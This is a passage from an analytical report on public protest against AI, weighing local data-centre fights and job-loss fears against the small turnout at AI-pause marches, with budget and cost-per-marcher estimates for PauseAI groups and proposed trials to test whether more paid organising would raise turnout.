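| Monterey Park, California, 2026 | Hundreds at a rally | Temporary halt, then a permanent ban by public vote | Wang; Fox Business |
| Archbald, Pennsylvania, 2026 | Not recorded | Council voted no on the last possible day | DeSmog |
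| Festus, Missouri, 2026 | Hundreds at a meeting | Council approved it | St. Louis Public Radio |
| Cassville, Wisconsin, 2026 | 44 voters | Ban passed 44–0 | Wisconsin Watch |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Not recorded | Township voted no, but construction began | Goldman |

Reporters write about towns that fight, so these cases make local opposition look more reliable than it is. They also can't show which feature matters most, because nearly every dispute has a visible harm, a deadline, an official who can refuse and neighbours who know each other. A campaign for a pause lacks nearly all of these features.

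### The fear of losing a job

Job loss is at least as tangible as a noisy data centre. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a 2026 Gallup poll in which 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. That is about 43 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. They have not held a large protest about it, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a gloomy message about AI and jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

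Workers who do act on this fear usually have a union and a contract. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, struck for 118. Pay was at least as important as AI in both strikes, but both unions won limits on AI. Studios can't require writers to use it, and they need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of that actor. As in data-centre disputes, there was a deadline (the expiry of the old contracts), the other side could grant the demands, and many of the strikers already knew each other from work.

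Most workers have no easy way to organise against job losses from AI. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union. People in different occupations and states may lose their jobs to the same model without knowing of each other, and they can't be sure that AI was the reason. Those who are laid off also leave the workplace where they might have organised. Graduates who can't find a first job have no employer to strike against, and towns don't hold public hearings when a company plans to stop hiring.

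*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 43 cases where people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. Individuals usually filed a complaint or lawsuit after a loss. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees often acted before any harm had occurred. Challenges were more successful when the harm was tangible and the challengers could trace it to someone, though even successes were often partial or temporary.

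One of their examples is the algorithm Britain used to set school-leaving grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. It gave many students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The students got their results on the same day, many had classmates with the same complaint, and the government could reverse the grades, which it did for England within four days. Redundancies caused by AI affect far more people but rarely happen all at once.

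Pi and colleagues included only cases in which identifiable people made demands of an identifiable organisation. Their study can help explain why some challenges succeed, but not how often a harm without a clear culprit goes unchallenged.

### From local grievances to a pause

People who fight a data centre could come to support a pause on frontier AI. Some already object to the technology companies as well as the building. At a rally in Philadelphia in August 2026, Sharmin Hossain told WHYY that "unaccountable tech companies" were using data centres to expand surveillance. Bryce Gustafson, an organiser in Indiana, told Wang that for many people there, data centres had become a physical sign of their mistrust of big technology companies and the politicians who welcomed them.

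Local governments have also made temporary halts seem ordinary. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. Some now do so before anyone proposes a project, to give themselves time to write rules (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). An AI pause has the same rationale, so voters who have accepted a pause on data centres may find it easier to accept one on AI.

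Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. If fighting data centres turned people against AI, these two shares should have risen too. This is the best evidence on the question, and it is discouraging for pause campaigners, but four months is a short time and a national survey includes few people who have campaigned against a data centre.

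Annenberg also found that 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, against 29 per cent of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at almost the same rate, 64 and 60 per cent. Local campaigns can therefore recruit people who like AI, which helps the campaigns grow but makes it harder to persuade their members to support a pause.

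Companies can also settle a local dispute without slowing their research. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) is a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI. It found that 58 per cent would let a project proceed, and 24 per cent would stop it, if the project disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own power infrastructure and went through public review. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that similar promises also weaken support for statewide moratoriums. A developer who loses in one county can also apply in the next, which satisfies residents of the first county while companies keep training new models.

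Enough local refusals could still slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer, even if no objector wanted that. New York and Texas had stopped issuing permits for large data centres by the time of Annenberg's report. But the biggest American technology companies had set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centres, so they can afford to look for sites elsewhere.

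Nobody seems to have recorded a local group that opposed a data centre and later joined a campaign for an AI pause. For now, the overlap comes mostly from AI campaigners taking up the data-centre issue. At the London march on 5 December 2026, which drew hundreds of people, Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" alongside demands for controls on data-centre growth. Campaigners there talked about the energy data centres use.

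Adding data centres to the demands did not draw a larger crowd than PauseAI's demand for a moratorium had two weeks earlier. But the marchers objected to data centres in general, and they went to Downing Street, where no one was about to vote on a particular site.

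## Organisers' records: low demand or low investment

Five first-time campaigners in Monterey Park drew hundreds of people to a rally in a city of 62,000. PauseAI UK has paid staff, but the march it co-organised in February 2026 drew about as many in a city of nine million. One explanation is low demand, meaning that few people want a pause enough to march for it. The other is low investment, meaning that many more would march but the campaign has paid hardly anyone to ask them. Hiring more organisers would be worth the money only if the problem is low investment.

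### How turnout should respond to money and invitations

Suppose 1,000 people came to PauseAI's London march in November 2026, which is Mills's count and the highest. Let W be the number who would have come if the campaign had asked them. Suppose each further £100,000 reaches the same share of the people whom earlier spending missed. If the present budget reaches a share s of W, a budget m times as large brings out W × (1 − (1 − s)^m) people.

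| Budget | Marchers if W is 1,200 | Marchers if W is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Double | 1,167 | 1,990 |
| Ten times | 1,200 | 9,562 |

If protests are small because few people want to march, the campaign has already found most of those who would and extra money will bring few more, whereas if organisers have simply spent too little, turnout will rise almost in proportion to spending.

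Demand can also be low without being exhausted. If one in 5,000 people comes when asked, more invitations will always bring more marchers, but each marcher will take about 5,000 invitations to recruit. Organisers therefore need to count how many people they invited as well as how many came.

A new paid organiser in a city should also have different effects under the two explanations. Someone who talks to 20 people on each of 220 working days meets 4,400 a year. If one in 100 of them marches, that is 44 people, and if the organiser costs £40,000 (a guess), each marcher costs about £900. The spending makes sense only if the 44 bring others. If each marcher brings an average of R extra people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and R is below 1, the total is 44 ÷ (1 − R), which is 88 when R is 0.5 and 440 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the crowd keeps growing until the city runs short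 of willing people. If demand is low, the organiser should find a few dozen enthusiasts and then stall.

Some campaigners have built their plans around raising R. Humans in Control, which has been training volunteers in American states that vote early in the presidential primaries, uses what it calls a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group thinks it matters less that people volunteer than whether they stay and whether their teams carry on without close direction from staff, and it thinks it is too early to tell whether they will.

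### What the campaign groups spend

PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run in mid-2026, including all its staff, according to Miller. PauseAI's global organisation had paid for everything so far but could continue only until the end of June. An appeal to individual donors had raised about £5,000 when Miller reported on it.

PauseAI US is larger. It had expenses of $249,095 and a surplus of $39,224 in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that publishes figures from non-profits' tax returns. In an appeal for 2025, it budgeted $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for running costs and between $7,500 and $15,000 for events, so nearly nine-tenths would go on staff. For the first half of 2025, it planned a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events.

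Much of that staff time goes to work other than marches, so the size of PauseAI US's crowds reflects little of what it does. By 2026 the group had founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails to them.

Neither Irreplaceable nor Stop the AI Race seems to have published a budget. Irreplaceable plans to bring "millions of people into the fight", but in August 2026 it stated on its careers form that it was not actively hiring for any role.

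These sums are too small to put a leaflet through every sympathiser's door. If 16.5 million British adults want a halt, PauseAI UK spends about 0.6 pence a year on each of them. If about 80 million American adults (30 per cent) do, PauseAI US spent about a third of a cent on each in 2024.

### The cost of each marcher

Dividing a group's annual budget by attendance at its protests gives a rough cost per attendance. PauseAI UK has a low and a high figure because the counts of its two main marches in 2026 are disputed. The lower count leaves out the marchers who came with Pull the Plug in February. The San Francisco attendance figures come from a discussion under *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a post from early 2025, where the organiser said attendance had stayed at about 25 to 40.

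| Group | Cost counted | Attendances counted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK, 2026 | £100,000 (everything) | 1,300 (300 in February, 1,000 in November) | £77 |
| PauseAI UK, 2026 | £100,000 (everything) | 550 (150 in February, 400 in November) | £182 |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | $249,095 (everything) | 160 (four San Francisco protests of 40) | About $1,560 |
| PauseAI US, 2025 plan | $7,500 to $15,000 (events only) | 100 to 160 (four protests of 25 to 40) | $47 to $150 |

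The $1,560 figure is far too high, because it ignores protests in other cities and divides the cost of a national lobbying operation among a few dozen people in San Francisco. PauseAI UK's costs for the year to June 2026 also cover conferences and an open letter to Google DeepMind. If marches took a fifth of its budget, each attendance cost between £15 and £36. All these figures exclude volunteers' unpaid hours.

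An average also can't show what it would cost to recruit one more marcher, which is what a donor needs to know. The first 50 people at a protest may be friends of the organisers who would have come without any recruitment spending, while the next 50 may each need a phone call.

No large protest campaign seems to have published both its spending and its turnout, so the best comparison is with a group that spends on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is over 130 times what PauseAI says it had operated on since 2023. Public First Action raised $20 million of its total in ten days. Its donors may have judged that marches achieve little, or may never have considered them.

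### The case for low investment

Da Rui and Fournes wrote in June 2026 that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI and that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in. They blamed a lack of money, and were more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement in under two years. They also conceded that some national groups had enough capacity for their newcomers, which suggests that money was not the limit everywhere.

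The claim is plausible partly because so few people do this work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from July 2026, estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. But advocates include people who write reports and brief officials, and the essay is mostly about policymakers who have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The ratio is therefore a reason to spend more on persuasion in general, but it is little evidence about marches.

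London offers the closest thing to a test of what a new organiser adds. In about June 2025 Miller began to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK, whose protests had drawn a few dozen people. Eight months later, about 150 people came to a protest with PauseAI. This fits his remark that attendance depends on the work put into organising. But AI was also getting more news coverage, and nobody knows how many would have come if he had kept his old hours.

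PauseAI US's protests in San Francisco did not grow, even though the group was spending roughly twice as much as PauseAI UK later would. This suggests that paying staff does not necessarily draw larger crowds. But the staff also served the rest of the country, so they may have spent little time on San Francisco.

Even if da Rui and Fournes are right, the table of budgets suggests that ten times the money would raise turnout at most tenfold, to about 10,000 for a London march, unless the new marchers recruited others. A crowd of 100,000 would need far more money than da Rui and Fournes are asking for, or a much higher R.

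### The case for low demand

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argues that PauseAI was protesting too early. Its author sees protest as a chain reaction, as Granovetter did, but believes it can't start until the public knows about the danger. Until then, a small protest may convince passers-by that people who worry about AI are cranks, making those passers-by harder to persuade later. The author offers no evidence for that harm, as the San Francisco organiser pointed out.

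The organiser wrote that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. A reader who had taken part in protests in Germany disagreed in the comments. He remembered campaigns against SOPA, an American bill on online piracy, and against a new railway station in his home town. Both had started large, grown a little over about a month and then shrunk. He thought media coverage and online discussion came before big protests, and that a movement that had not grown for many months was unlikely to start growing.

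Other readers answered that such protests were less spontaneous than they looked. The station was in Stuttgart, in a region with decades of environmental protest. The organiser said that the Women's March had brought together groups that had long held smaller demonstrations. Another reader listed large protests that followed sudden events, including those over the killing of George Floyd in 2020, but added that they relied on movements ready to mobilise.

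The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The reader accepted that older campaigns had prepared the ground in Stuttgart, and doubted only that years of small protests on the same subject had done so. He argued that organisers can do little to increase turnout until the subject gets public attention, so money spent on small protests before then is mostly wasted. He did not claim that the public was indifferent to AI.

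A volunteer who handed out PauseAI flyers reported that nearly everyone he met disliked AI. He estimated that between a quarter and a half were open to the idea that it might cause extinction, and the strongest resistance came from people who thought social change was impossible. This is one person's impression of people who stopped to talk, but it suggests that fatalism, more than disagreement, keeps demand for a march low.

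The reader's prediction about stalled movements has been only moderately accurate. San Francisco's protests grew from 25–40 people in early 2025 to the low hundreds in July 2026, before the September warnings. But another group, Stop the AI Race, organised the July march and asked for a conditional pause. Attendance was back to about two dozen at the October walkout outside OpenAI, by KQED's count.

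### Autumn 2026

The autumn should have helped to settle the dispute, because attention, sign-ups and organising all increased within a few weeks. About two dozen people came to the rally outside the Dreamforce conference nine days after Coxon resigned, although his resignation had given the campaign more publicity than any group could have bought. If attention matters most and organising adds little, the crowds in September should have been large.

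The reader from Germany could reply that the coverage gave people nothing specific to stop, whereas SOPA was a bill before Congress and the Stuttgart station was a building site. Attention may produce a large protest only when there is also a decision to oppose.

The low-investment explanation fits the records little better. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's list, but very few of them marched in November. That looks like low demand even among people worried enough to sign up.

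But being on a list is different from having someone ask you to come. At five minutes a call, phoning 30,000 people would take 2,500 hours, which is full-time work for seven people from mid-September to 21 November. PauseAI UK had a director, a deputy and some volunteers, so most people on the list probably heard about the march by email. A hundred volunteers could have made the calls in 25 hours each, but somebody would have had to recruit and train them first.

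It is also unclear how much paid organising increased that autumn. Humans in Control hired Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, as its director in August. It planned a day of public presentations across the United States for 14 November, but seems to have published no attendance figures. Irreplaceable's partners had little time to organise anything for its walkout. PauseAI's global organisation had expected to run out of money in October. Organising therefore probably increased much less than attention did, and the increase came too late for most of the protests.

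### Conditions for a mass protest

People on both sides of the dispute think a mass protest needs several things at once, though they disagree about which one is missing.

| Condition | Who proposes it | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The public knows about the danger | *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* | Largely met after the September warnings |
| An organisation is ready to absorb newcomers | Da Rui and Fournes | Partly met in London, with very few staff |
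| Volunteers recruit and lead others | Humans in Control | Too early to tell |
| Unions, churches and other groups join | Irreplaceable | Planned for 2027 |
| An AI disaster frightens the public | Miller | Not met |

Da Rui and Fournes agree with their critics that mass protest would probably need a sudden event to set it off. But da Rui and Fournes want to build the organisation now, because nobody can train hundreds of volunteers in the week after a disaster. Their critics would expect the event to create the organisation, or older movements to supply it. What happened in September partly supports da Rui and Fournes, since the newcomers arrived within days and few of them were on the streets ten weeks later.

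### Trials that could separate the explanations

Phoning a random half of PauseAI UK's list would show whether a personal request brings out people who have already signed up. To find out how many other people are willing to march, organisers would have to invite people who are not on the list.

Organisers could pick 1,000 London streets with about 100 residents each and deliver leaflets inviting people to a march to a random half of the streets. Each leaflet would carry a code for its street, and stewards at the march would ask everyone for a postcode. If 1,000 people marched from all of London, about five or six would come from the 50,000 residents of the streets without leaflets. If the leaflets persuaded one in 500 of the people who received them, they would bring about 100 extra marchers. If they persuaded only one in 5,000, they would bring ten. At an assumed 10 pence a leaflet, the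 trial would cost £5,000, or £50 per extra marcher at the higher response rate and £500 at the lower.

A poor result would not quite prove that demand is low, because the Dutch peace movement's experience suggests that leaflets motivate people much less than friends do. Organisers take months to build those friendships, so a trial of organisers has to last months too.

Campaigners could test whether paid organisers increase turnout by choosing ten pairs of cities, matched on population, number of students and existing sign-ups. A coin toss would decide which city in each pair got a paid organiser for a year, while volunteers in the other carried on as before. All 20 cities would hold a march on the same Saturday, and independent observers would count the crowds. If organisers made no difference, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that the cities with organisers would draw the larger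 crowd in at least nine of the ten pairs.

The size of the difference in turnout would matter more than whether there was one, because a full-time organiser should be able to bring at least somebody. Campaigners and sceptics could agree beforehand what would count as success, such as crowds three times as large or a cost of under £100 per extra marcher. A second march six months after the organisers left would show whether their recruits were bringing others. National news would reach both cities in a pair, so even a disaster halfway through would not spoil the comparison. It might also show whether cities with an organiser gained more marchers from the news.

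At £40,000 each, ten organisers would cost £400,000. That is four times PauseAI UK's annual budget and less than 1 per cent of what Public First Action had raised by June. A cheaper start would be for PauseAI US to publish, for each of its 50 local groups, the date it began, the hours of staff time it received and the attendance at every protest. Staff probably went first to the cities where people were keenest, so the records would overstate the organisers' effect. If attendance stayed flat even there, that would be strong evidence of low demand.
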